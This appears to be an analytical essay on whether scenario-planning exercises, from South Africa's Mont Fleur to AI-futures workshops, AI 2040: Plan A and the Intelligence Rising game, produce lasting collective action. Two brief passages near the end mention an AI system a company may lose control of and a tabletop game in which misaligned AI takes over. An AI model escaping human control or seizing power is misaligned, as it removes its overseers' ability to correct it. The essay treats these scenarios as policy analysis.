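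ANC leaders were also hearing warnings about overspending from others. Two financial companies, Old Mutual and Nedcor, had paid for their own scenarios, which their team presented to more than 45,000 South Africans, including members of the ANC executive. *Elite Transition* (Bond, 2000) reports that these scenarios labelled populism "the worst option of all". Mandela regularly met Harry Oppenheimer, the country's most prominent businessman. *The role and influence of the IMF on economic policy* (Padayachee and Fine, 2018) notes that many commentators consider a 1993 loan from the International Monetary Fund a key factor in the ANC's change of policy.

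Critics on the left also think exercises like Mont Fleur had influence, and their view is some evidence of it because they have no reason to flatter Kahane. Bond calls Mont Fleur a contest "rigged from the start", whose real purpose was to discredit the ANC's promise of growth through redistribution. Africa Is a Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) describes it as probably the best-known of several attempts to steer ANC policymakers towards orthodox economics. But these critics are describing a long campaign by many organisations, in which Mont Fleur's own share would have been small.

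*Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) left open the question of Mont Fleur's influence. Galer, a former scenario planner in industry who was sympathetic to the method, pointed out that the main study of that influence, commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme, relied mostly on interviews with participants. He also noted that the Old Mutual and Nedcor scenarios seemed to rest on more rigorous analysis than Mont Fleur, yet appeared to be less well known among planners than other South African scenarios that had reached fewer people.

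Mont Fleur probably made it easier for people on the left to argue for caution, but the ANC might well have adopted something like GEAR without the exercise.

### Destino Colombia

In 1995 the businessman Manuel José Carvajal read about Mont Fleur and wanted to try something similar in Colombia, where the army, guerrillas, paramilitaries and drug traffickers had been fighting for decades. Kahane tells the story in *New Stories Can Generate New Realities* (The Systems Thinker). Carvajal was about to give up for lack of support when he met Juan Manuel Santos, a journalist turned politician who had had the same idea. They called a meeting of national leaders. Santos knew he was too partisan to be the convener, so after the meeting he stepped aside for a more neutral committee.

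The committee's team included politicians, military officers, business people, trade unionists, peasants and paramilitaries. Both main left-wing guerrilla groups took part by telephone, with three men calling from prison and one from exile in Costa Rica. The committee excluded drug traffickers. It also excluded President Ernesto Samper's administration, because many people believed traffickers had helped pay for his election campaign. Carvajal later thought excluding the administration was a mistake, since it ignored the results for the rest of its term.

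Over ten days in 1997 the team wrote four stories. In "When the Sun Rises We'll See", Colombians do nothing about their problems and the country slides into chaos. In "A Bird in the Hand Is Worth Two in the Bush", the government and the guerrillas negotiate a compromise. In "Forward March!", a frustrated public backs a military campaign to crush the guerrillas. In "In Unity Lies Strength", people build respect and cooperation from the bottom up. "Forward March!" reflected the views of a landowner on the team. He had told the others, including guerrillas, that he did not trust the guerrillas and thought more military pressure was the best hope for peace.

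The team put a summary in all the major newspapers, showed a video on national television and held public meetings in the regional capitals. Kahane never heard of anything that resulted from this. A 2004 report for the UNDP called the project "a treasure still to be revealed". The political scientist Angelika Rettberg evaluated the project two years later and concluded in her report, *Destino Colombia*, that it had been decisive for the participants personally but had done little for public policy.

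The personal effects may have been considerable. Iván Duque, a paramilitary commander (not the later president), stayed up late at one workshop drinking and playing the guitar with Jaime Caicedo, the head of the Communist Party. Kahane heard years later that Duque's superior had sent men to kill Caicedo, and that Duque had talked the superior out of it because he and Caicedo had been on the team together. If this second-hand story is true, the exercise saved a life, an effect that would not appear in a study of public policy.

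The project's reputation improved as events came to resemble its scenarios. By 2007 Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, thought Colombia was moving through them. President Andrés Pastrana had tried to negotiate with the guerrillas and failed, and his successor, Álvaro Uribe, was fighting them. In 2012 Santos, by then president, called the scenarios "more prophetic than academic" and said his National Unity government was beginning to bring about "In Unity Lies Strength". He later signed a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. Several years after that, he went further, telling Kahane (2021) in an interview in *Facilitating Breakthrough on Peace* that the document was "exactly what happened".

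People who praise the scenarios this way are treating a set of alternatives as a forecast. The team offered four possible futures and did not predict that Colombia would go through them one after another. Four stories can be arranged in 24 orders, and someone who already knew the outcome could have found several of those orders prophetic. Colombia could also hardly have avoided all four stories, because they cover most of what a country can do about a guerrilla war: neglect it, negotiate, fight or try to reconcile people.

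Santos is the best witness to whether the scenarios influenced him, but he is not neutral. He had helped start the project, and he gave his 2012 speech at the launch of one of Kahane's books, when he had his own political programme to promote. In the 2021 interview he explained in some detail how he had made peace. He credited his army's advantage, his weekly conversations with victims, and a doctrine he had copied from the Israeli leader Yitzhak Rabin, of negotiating as if there were no fighting and fighting as if there were no negotiations. He mentioned the scenarios only at the end, while thanking Kahane.

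Mockus suggested another way the scenarios might have had an effect. He suspected that some landowners and business people had decided "Forward March!" was the best option and proposed it to Uribe as a blueprint. If so, participants or readers did act together on a shared scenario, but not the one most of the team had hoped for.

### Drug policy in the Americas

Santos also had a part in the next exercise, as he presided over the 2012 Summit of the Americas in Cartagena, where heads of government asked the Organization of American States (OAS) to study the drug problem and explore new approaches. The OAS secretary general, José Miguel Insulza, led the work, and two non-governmental organisations, including Reos Partners, ran the scenario exercise. According to Truthout's *Intriguing Results From the OAS Drug Policy Scenario Workshop*, the team drew on people from security, justice, health,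 education, business, politics and indigenous cultures.

The OAS's *Scenarios for the Drug Problem in the Americas* (2013) contains four stories that run to 2025. In Together, governments concentrate on strengthening their courts, police and other institutions. In Pathways, some governments try legal regulation, starting with cannabis. In Resilience, communities tackle the social problems behind drug use and violence. In Disruption, some countries decide that fighting the trade is too great a burden and stop. The OAS published the scenarios in May with a longer analytical report. According to the Transnational Institute, a research organisation, the OAS did not intend either as a policy recommendation.

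Less than a month later the OAS General Assembly met in Guatemala to discuss the subject. The OAS later described a "huge, immediate impact". In October, a more detached UK government (2013) newsletter reported that many people thought the work groundbreaking because it treated decriminalisation and legalisation as legitimate options. A Guatemalan minister said that before the Cartagena summit nobody in government had wanted to challenge the existing policy.

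So officials probably did become freer to discuss legalisation in public, but it is much harder to credit the scenarios for this. The analytical report came out on the same day and ended with some far-reaching policy options. The change had also begun before either document existed. Voters in Washington and Colorado approved legal cannabis in November 2012, two months before Insulza addressed the scenario meeting in Panama City, and the UN General Assembly decided that December to hold a special session on drugs in 2016. Transform (2013), a British group that campaigns for legal regulation, welcomed the OAS report but observed that its reform scenario was "already unfolding in reality". Brookings' *How Will the OAS Report Affect the Drug-Policy Debate?* called the report's conclusions almost inevitable, given how many former presidents, campaign groups and governments in the region had been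 pushing for change.

The scenarios could still have been useful to a cautious official, who could now raise legalisation by citing the OAS instead of a campaign group. But the scenarios did not commit anyone to anything. Truthout considered this an advantage, since people could debate the options without the political risk of endorsing one.

Readers disagreed about whether the OAS had taken a position. The Council on Foreign Relations praised it for setting out alternatives without endorsing any, while Brookings thought it had "subtly but surely" condemned the American approach. Insulza presented the work as the start of a discussion, but the International Crisis Group noted that news reports focused on marijuana legalisation.

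### Technology Foresight in Britain

The British government announced its Technology Foresight programme in a 1993 white paper on science policy. The Office of Science and Technology set up 15 panels, each covering a sector such as chemicals or health, with members from companies, universities and government. The panels consulted several thousand other experts, partly through a Delphi survey, in which organisers ask experts for estimates, show them the pooled answers and then ask again. In 1995 the panels published their reports, and the steering group chose 27 priorities for science and technology. The programme combined the survey's forecasts with choices about what the country should do.

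The government also set up a Foresight Challenge fund of £30 million for joint research projects, to which companies had to contribute. This required a financial commitment that nobody at Mont Fleur had to make, but the fund came to only about 2% of one year's science budget. The government also asked the research councils, which pay for much of the research in British universities, to take Foresight's priorities into account. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because a council could describe work it had already planned as a response to Foresight. The panels had also consulted the same scientific community that advised the councils, so the two might have reached similar priorities anyway.

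Ben Martin and Ron Johnston examined the British, Australian and New Zealand programmes in *Technology Foresight for Wiring Up the National Innovation System* (1999). They argued that foresight helped set priorities and also connected companies, universities and government so that they could learn from each other more effectively. This is plausible, but Martin had helped formulate the "five Cs" and sat on the British programme's steering group.

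New contacts tend to fade if people have no reason to keep meeting. In 2002 the government switched to running a few projects at a time. Each had a minister as its sponsor, who was responsible for acting on the results, and a review one year after it reported to check whether the minister had done so.

### Dinokeng

In 2008 a group of prominent South Africans tried to repeat the success of Mont Fleur. The six conveners included Maphai, who had helped convene the original, and Graça Machel, Mandela's wife. Kahane facilitated again, and Old Mutual and Nedbank funded the exercise. The 35 members came from political parties, government, business, trade unions, religious groups, universities and the media. They held four workshops between August 2008 and February 2009.

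The Dinokeng Scenario Team's *3 Futures for South Africa* tells three stories about the country in 2020. In Walk Apart, the government and citizens disengage from each other and the country declines. In Walk Behind, the state takes on a larger role than it can handle. In Walk Together, citizens work with the state and hold it to account. The team thought the state was already weak and warned that relying on it for more would be "a recipe for disaster". It described the document as its collective wisdom but "not a consensus position".

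One of the report's writers sent it to Manuel on the day of the launch. The writer said in the Mail & Guardian that Manuel read it in little over an hour and immediately questioned its conclusion that the state was weakening. A critic in the same newspaper objected that the story about continuing present policies assumed the government would not adapt as conditions changed.

Reos Partners reported that Dinokeng was well received by a range of audiences and that team members had formed relationships across deep differences. The scenarios stayed in public debate for the rest of 2009 and then largely disappeared from it. *Dinokeng Scenarios*, a Reos Institute case study (Sanghvi and Eisenstadt, 2013), dates the project to 2008–2012, so the organisers seem to have continued after public interest faded. In 2011 Kahane thought South Africa was already moving into the Walk Together scenario. A writer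 in the Daily Maverick (2015) complained that the plan the governing party had adopted still offered no unifying vision.

None of these accounts identifies a lasting coalition or a policy that came out of Dinokeng. Dinokeng may have had effects that nobody looked for, since Mont Fleur has attracted far more research. The comparison is still useful because the two exercises had so much in common. Dinokeng also had powerful participants, including Aaron Motsoaledi, who became health minister in May 2009.

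The political situation had changed. In 1992 neither the government nor the ANC could reach a settlement without the other, and the ANC had not yet decided on its economic policy. In 2009 the ANC had just won nearly two-thirds of the vote and did not need the agreement of 35 public figures. ANC leaders had also heard about Icarus from their own economists, whereas the warning about a weak state came from a mixed group with funding from two financial companies. Finally, Icarus addressed a specific decision, how much a new government should spend. Walk Together asked citizens in general to become more engaged, and nobody can check whether they have.

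### What evaluators could measure

Evaluators have studied all these exercises in some form, but often from close by and with methods that cannot isolate an effect.

| Exercise | Who assessed it | Main evidence | Time since the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mont Fleur | Researchers working for the UNDP | Interviews, mostly with participants | About 8 years |
| Destino Colombia | Rettberg | Case study | About 9 years |
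| Drug-policy scenarios | UK government | Summary of the public debate | 5 months |
| Technology Foresight | Martin and Johnston | Comparison of three countries' programmes | About 4 years |
| Dinokeng | Sanghvi and Eisenstadt | Case study for the facilitator's institute | About 4 years |

In a broader review from environmental research, *Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (2015), Elisa Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared 23 exercises in which researchers and local people wrote scenarios about the future of a particular place. They looked at each exercise's aims, methods, process and results, and at whether anyone had monitored it. They concluded that the exercises had built common understanding and helped people learn about planning, but that the field needed much more systematic evaluation before anyone could judge whether such exercises promote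 collective action. Their caution carries weight because they had run the 23 exercises themselves and had good reason to report that participants went on to act together.

Testimony from participants is weak evidence of political influence, because people who have spent nine days on an exercise in interesting company will often speak well of it whatever it achieved. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an exercise influenced policy, and then hears a participant call it decisive. If 80% of participants would say this of an exercise that had influence, and 60% would say it of one that had none, the chance rises only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. The percentages are invented, but testimony will change the estimate only slightly whenever participants would have said much the same thing either way. A second participant's testimony adds less than the first's if the two have been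 telling each other the same story for years.

Famous successes are also a biased sample. Kahane's 2010 article mentions further projects in Argentina, Canada, Guatemala, Israel and the United States, none of them as well known as Mont Fleur. If organisers run 20 exercises in countries where a welcome political change has a one in five chance of happening anyway, about four will look like successes even if none had any effect, and writers will naturally pick those four. Kahane himself describes his 20 years of experience as mostly "not really knowing" whether the processes had failed or succeeded.

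Records made at the time would help more than further interviews. Before the first workshop, an organiser could ask everyone on the invitation list which policies they would accept, then ask again a year later. If attendees had changed their minds much more than those who were too busy to come, the exercise would be a likely reason, although people who make time for a workshop may already be more open to persuasion. A historian could also compare drafts of a party's programme from before and after its members took part.

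### Where something lasted

With so few cases, any list of conditions for success is tentative. Timing seems to matter most, and Kahane makes the same point in his introduction in the Global Business Network report. Mont Fleur took place when the parties had to reach a settlement but had not yet decided what to do with it. The American chipmakers of the 1990s also drew up their roadmaps while they could still choose when to invest.

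It also helps if participants can persuade their own side and later hold office, as Manuel, Mboweni and Santos did, though Motsoaledi's appointment suggests that having a team member become a minister is not enough. Organisers can't know who will hold office, so they have to invite many plausible candidates.

Leaving out people who can ignore or obstruct the results is risky, as Carvajal found with Samper's government. Inkatha was absent from Mont Fleur and refused to take part in South Africa's 1994 election until about a week before the vote. Inviting Inkatha to three workshops might not have changed that, but the participants worked out the scenarios' common vocabulary without one of the parties that most needed persuading.

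Somebody also has to keep the work going after an exercise ends. Rettberg's evaluation recommended that future exercises find institutional partners and plan their follow-up, which Destino Colombia had failed to do. The British programme had a government office and a fund, and the chip industry kept revising its roadmaps. Mont Fleur is an exception, since its team broke up at the end of 1992 and left no organisation behind.

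The Mont Fleur scenarios left some memorable names for failure, which made small public commitments possible. Mboweni's audience of bankers knew that Icarus stood for a government that overspends. A central bank governor who promises them that he is not Icarus, and then lets the government spend freely, will lose credibility that he needs. "Flamingo", the name for success, was less useful for this purpose because any government could claim to be one.

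## Workshops and joint projects on AI futures

The Mont Fleur team spent nine days together and included people who would soon run South Africa's economy. Workshops on AI futures in Hungary, Brussels and Berlin lasted between three hours and two days. None of them assembled the companies and governments that would have to agree to a slowdown or an inspection scheme. Their organisers wanted more modest results, such as a description of a good future or a list of policies.

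### Visions from small groups

Members of the 2022 Hungarian backcasting panel began by writing short headlines from an ideal future, in groups that kept changing, and the researchers combined these into a single vision. In it, AI is open source, its ownership is spread widely, people oversee its development, and profit matters less than it does now. The researchers then mapped how the parts of the vision affect each other. Individual well-being was at the centre, with ten other factors affecting it.

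The panel agreed on a lot in two days, and its makeup helps to explain why. All the members were white and all but one were men, although the researchers had tried to find a more varied group. The members also gave up nothing by agreeing. In the future they described, a company that sells access to a closed model would have to change its whole business, but the exercise did not require any company to accept that. Nor did the panel discuss European Union regulation, although the EU was then negotiating its AI Act and could have taken some of the early steps. The researchers analysed what the panel wanted, so their analysis cannot show whether anyone acted on it.

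Some organisers deliberately avoid a single vision. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants imagined desirable futures ten years ahead and turned them into action plans. The organisers did not seek consensus because they thought doing so would discourage people from voicing conflicting interests and minority views. The same worry applies to the Hungarian text, because it does not show who gave way. A coalition still has to find out eventually which actions all its members would support.

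At a workshop in Berlin, SCRIPTS, a research centre that studies challenges to liberal democracy, asked three groups of five to imagine AI over the next ten years. The organisers decided in advance that one group would write a dystopia, one a utopia and one something in between, each with help from a science-fiction expert. In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, Hermann (2026) describes the utopian group, which she led. The group listed AI applications its members would like, such as fair healthcare and digital assistants that help citizens deal with public offices, and then described an ordinary day in the life of a teenager called Kai. The workshop lasted three hours, and participants had one hour to build their scenario.

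Hermann had expected clichés, but she reports that everyone in the group was enthusiastic. One man told her he had never thought so positively about the future, and that if something can be imagined, it can be realised. His hope may have been good for him, but his reasoning was wrong, because an hour spent describing Kai's day doesn't show whether anyone will pay for the healthcare.

This is a facilitator's impression of her own group, which had been told to be hopeful. A survey of all 15 participants could separate the effect of the workshop from the effect of the assignment. If even the five people who wrote the dystopia left more hopeful than they came, the workshop itself probably helped, but if only the utopian group did, the instructions would be a better explanation.

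### Planning for futures nobody chose

CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, gave its participants much less freedom. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller et al., 2025) describes a two-day exercise about Europe in 2045 with 15 outside experts and six from CEPS. The outside experts included people from the OECD, LinkedIn, KPMG and the Future of Life Institute.

CEPS had already chosen four uncertainties. The two about the wider world were whether countries coordinate their governance of AI and whether markets or governments lead research. The two about work were whether AI's abilities grow exponentially or at a slowing rate and whether AI replaces workers or assists them. Each pair produced a grid of four scenarios. On the first day, one group worked on each grid and wrote headlines from 2045. The groups then checked each other's logic, putting blue dots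 on points that followed from the assumptions and red dots on apparent fallacies.

The dots led to a revision of one scenario. One group had assumed that, in a world of coordinated governance and market-led research, states would be weak and technology companies would set the standards. The reviewers challenged this, and in the second version coordination gives governments the power to enforce rules.

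Participants then voted on which scenarios from the two grids were most likely to occur together, and CEPS used the votes to choose two combined futures. In one, the world coordinates, companies lead, and AI rapidly automates work. In the other, the world is fragmented, governments lead, and slower AI mostly assists workers. On the second day, each group took one of these futures and worked backward from it to identify the policies that would make the most of it.

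CEPS calls this backcasting, but notes that participants "were not working with a desired future" and struggled to devise helpful policies within the limits of a world they had not chosen. The result was closer to contingency planning than to a shared aim. The group working on rapid automation thought tax incentives for training and public-private partnerships for computing power would be fairly easy, and large-scale redistribution very hard. It kept returning to a universal basic income without settling who would administer it or how much would be enough.

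Policies that both groups proposed are relevant to coalition building because people who expect very different futures could support them. For example, both groups wanted public-private cooperation on computing infrastructure. But CEPS had given participants a list of guiding questions, including how to ensure access to computing infrastructure, so some of the agreement may have come from the organisers. The report also says that not all participants agree with everything in it, so a minister cannot tell from it which of them would defend a particular policy in public.

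The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, used expert interviews instead of a workshop for its 2025 AI Pathways project. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios after interviewing the experts and sending them drafts. In the Tool AI pathway, people get many of the benefits they hope for from AGI by using powerful assistive systems with little ability to act on their own. In the d/acc pathway (for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many groups develop technology from the bottom up, with an emphasis on defences.

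The institute says it was not prescribing a single preferred outcome, but it chose two futures that it thought deserved more attention and hoped readers would consider which paths were worth pursuing. The project therefore falls somewhere between exploration and advocacy. It lists 26 contributors, including Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency project Ethereum and employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but asks readers not to assume that any of them endorse the scenarios. People can speak more freely in an interview on those terms, but an AI company reading the list learns nothing about what its competitors would accept.

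The project also turned key milestones in each pathway into questions on Metaculus. A reader who likes the Tool AI story can give one of its milestones a low probability without arguing against the story. The questions came with a $5,000 prize to be split among the eight people who wrote the best comments, so it rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts. Neither the comments nor the forecasts would show whether anyone had decided to build tool AI.

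### Playing at competition

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players do not have to agree on a good future. They usually form four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents two years, during which a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, some of which it can keep secret. All the teams' choices take effect at once, and a facilitator works out the results. A session lasts about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began.

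*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few of these games. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about the risks.

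This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that understanding the danger will be enough to produce restraint, but it comes from a game. Players had conditions for winning, and breaking a treaty had little effect on them once they had gone home. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in each session, and helped write the paper. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge most of this, including that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

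The facilitators believe that players learned a lot. They think players came to take very rapid change seriously, became humbler about strategy, and better understood how governments and companies affect each other. They describe these as "facilitator impressions". Making new contacts was probably not a major benefit, since in 38 of the games the players came from an existing group.

The lessons players draw could help or hinder a coalition. After watching several treaties collapse, one player may conclude that inspections are essential, as the facilitators recommend, while another may conclude that rivals always cheat and that signing anything is foolish. Researchers could survey players to find out which reaction is more common.

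The game's organisers have long planned to publish such evidence. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, called their findings preliminary after more than 30 events. CSER says that facilitators survey participants before and after play and that results will appear shortly. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, estimates in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) that about 150 people had played in the previous 18 months. It also mentions a paper in preparation on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, which did not seem to have come out by December 2026.

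Most players have been students, researchers or staff of companies and think tanks, but in a documentary listed as Labocine's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), the writer Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the US play a war game on AI. A leader may learn something from such a game, but anyone playing on camera also has a reason to look responsible.

### Before and after

Researchers can measure some effects of a workshop with a short survey. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), 31 participants rated 22 statements about a workshop on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, they gave 1.00 to the statement that the initial AI-generated images matched the future they imagined, and 1.87 to the same statement about the images they produced through discussion. This suggests that the discussion helped them express what they wanted. According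 to the paper, ratings given afterwards cannot show how participants' concerns changed during the workshop.

Asking people the same questions before and after an event gives better evidence of change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such answers from 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The event was not a futures exercise, and an audience that begins with an average estimate of 50.5% is unusually worried. Without a comparison group, some of the change could also come from people giving the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Still, before-and-after questionnaires would have given SCRIPTS much better evidence about hope than one participant's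 remark did.

Even a good survey of this kind measures opinions, which people can change without doing anything differently. The organisers' accounts of the Hungarian, CEPS, Foresight Institute and SCRIPTS projects contain visions, policy ideas and some enthusiasm, but none describes a participant committing to do anything afterwards. The CEPS workshop may well have led to useful contacts, since people from companies, campaign groups and an international organisation worked together for two days, but its report does not trace them.

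### Common ground without a common forecast

Two widely read texts of April 2025 gave very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* described superintelligence arriving within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet had. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there is no need to prepare for risks that are not immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

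In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre in Washington. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, later drafted a list of shared views, and members of both teams rewrote it until they were satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

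The statement has 11 points. The first five are mostly about what AI will be able to do. For example, all the authors think "strong AGI" will probably not arrive before 2029. By this they mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", since their median estimates were 2030 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2035 (Eli Lifland) and 2033 (Larsen).

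The other six points are about safety and policy. The authors want governments to require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures. They also call for independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons. They agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, which a reader might not expect from the *AI 2027* team.

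Large disagreements remain behind many of the points.

| What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests | How much high test scores say about AI's ability to do real jobs |
| Strong AGI, if it came within ten years, would not be a normal technology | Whether labs can build it soon, or only through slow feedback from the real world |
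| Nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the values its developers intend | Whether other controls would be enough for much more capable AI |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would progress that fast |

Some of the agreement comes from cautious wording. The paper calls it "possible" that AI will master all the tests cited in leading companies' 2025 technical reports by 2027 or 2028. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign that sentence. The recommendation on audits is more informative, because a person who thought audits were a waste of money could not sign it.

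People who disagree about the future of AI can work together without changing each other's views, and changing those views seems to be difficult. In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence. The worried group put the chance by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions about the years to 2030 whose answers would change their minds most. Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the study.

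Whether a coalition needs a common forecast depends on what it wants to do. Suppose audits cost 1 and bring benefits of 2 if AI develops slowly and 20 if superintelligence comes soon. They are worth the cost in both cases, whatever a person's forecast. Suppose also that a slowdown costs 30 and brings benefits of 100 if superintelligence comes soon, but none otherwise. If p is the chance that it comes soon, the slowdown is worth supporting only when 100p is greater than 30, or p is above 0.3. A person who puts p at 0.6 and a person who puts it at 0.05 can campaign together for audits but will disagree about the slowdown, even if they have the same values and trust each other completely.

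The figures are invented, but the statement follows this pattern. It recommends measures that look sensible on either view, and none of its 11 points calls for slowing AI down. Eight months later, Plan A, from the *AI 2027* team, recommended a slowdown, which goes well beyond what the two sides had agreed on.

The statement is also an imperfect test of whether people can cooperate without a common forecast, because its authors shared one for the next few years. That forecast was vulnerable to faster progress, since Kokotajlo's 2026 estimate of late 2028 for fully automated AI research leaves little of the quiet period the authors had expected to last until 2029. The recommendation on audits still holds, since audits would also be useful if AI progressed faster.

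The statement commits its authors to very little. They say they are still working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures is arriving, but they set no date. Their other recommendations are for governments and developers, who did not sign. Almost the only constraint on the authors is that they would lose some credibility if they later opposed audits.

The statement may matter more for how it affects other people's arguments. A legislator who opposes audits will find it harder to argue that only people who fear superintelligence want them, because Narayanan and Kapoor want them too. One reader on Asterisk's website thanked the authors for "removing ammunition" from people who treat disagreement among experts as a reason to abandon caution. No AI company signed the statement. A company that signed the same 11 points would be agreeing to outside audits during its training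 runs, which would place some burden on it.

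## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommendation written as a scenario

On 9 July 2026, the *AI 2027* team published its plan for a slowdown as a story of about 90 pages, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the story, the United States and China make a deal that lets each check on the other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project subtitled its announcement "The least bad plan we currently know of".

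### The deal

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for company executives, summarises the scenario year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that barely changes the AI race. By 2028 companies are building data centres worth twice the American military budget, and AI dominates the presidential election. The scenario does not specify the winner. In 2029 the president proposes a deal and China accepts. Chipmakers and data-centre owners declare their large purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops, although people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power, and most of the world has joined the deal.

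Research starts again in 2030 under four principles. The members go slowly enough to be confident about safety, publish almost all their AI research, let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and keep the progress reversible. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they pause and spend several years working out how to make more capable systems trustworthy.

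The oddest part of the plan is meant to keep it reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's director, explained the reasoning on a podcast by Lawfare, a site about law and security. He estimates that AI research with 100 times as much computing power would go about ten times as fast, so if the deal collapsed after years of building, the new race would be worse than the old one. Plan A therefore gives each country switches that can destroy the other's new data centres. It also has the US build its data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. An owner about to lose its machines would destroy them first, leaving both countries roughly where they started.

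Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Every American adult receives a dividend from AI, which starts at $45,000 a year and reaches about $1 million by 2035. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that this would satisfy even people who want growth as fast as possible. China also gains, because the deal guarantees it a tie in a race it is losing. Other countries get data centres and a share of the wealth.

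So Plan A offers something to nearly everyone whose consent it needs, which is sensible for a plan that depends on a coalition. But the offer attracts only people who believe its economics. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who doubted that any path to 50% growth in one year was more than "science fantasy". If Pethokoukis is right, the safety case for the deal might still hold, but most of the money for buying people's agreement would not exist.

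Six people wrote Plan A. Thomas Larsen started the project and had the final say, and Kokotajlo supplied many of the main ideas. The team asked outsiders to criticise drafts and ran many tabletop exercises, in which players play governments and companies. The project was still hardly participatory, since none of the six represents a government or company that would have to sign the deal, and China's acceptance in the scenario reflects their judgement of what China would do.

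### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project explained in advance, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, why it would present policy as a story. It asks anyone with a proposal to try writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring their own interests for no reason.

Many proposals quickly run into trouble. Someone who wants America to beat China to AGI has to decide what America does with its lead in the year before China catches up. Someone who wants to retrain workers displaced by AI has to say which jobs they will move into, and why AI will not take those too. The team also tests a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. In its example, a company two months ahead of a Chinese rival is unsure whether it can trust its best system. The company would lose its lead by shutting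 the system down, but may lose control if it continues. Liability might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to help the company decide.

Scrutiny changed Plan A too. Its authors wanted the US and China to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". This also changed what they thought governments should do now.

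In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the plan does not require new technology. Inspectors could visit every data centre and confirm by touch that the chips were cold and switched off. That would be very expensive, because the chips could not serve customers in the meantime. He estimates that developing and making the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and take six to 18 months in a crash programme. The programme in the scenario would therefore make a pause much cheaper and so easier for a president to accept.

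Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should insist on seeing one, but should not award the contract just because the firm supplied it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the stronger objection that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply stipulate the political transformation the policy depends on. This is a good objection to any claim that the story shows the deal is achievable, but the story can still expose problems that would arise once governments had signed.

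The team has run about 100 tabletop exercises, and in about ten of them the players began with an informal agreement between the US and China already in place. Those games went much better on average than the rest, but some still ended badly. In one, the players limited computing power without making research transparent. They learned little about safety over several years, and then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. That is a useful warning for anyone negotiating such a deal, but the games, like the scenario, cannot show how likely a deal is, because the organisers supplied it.

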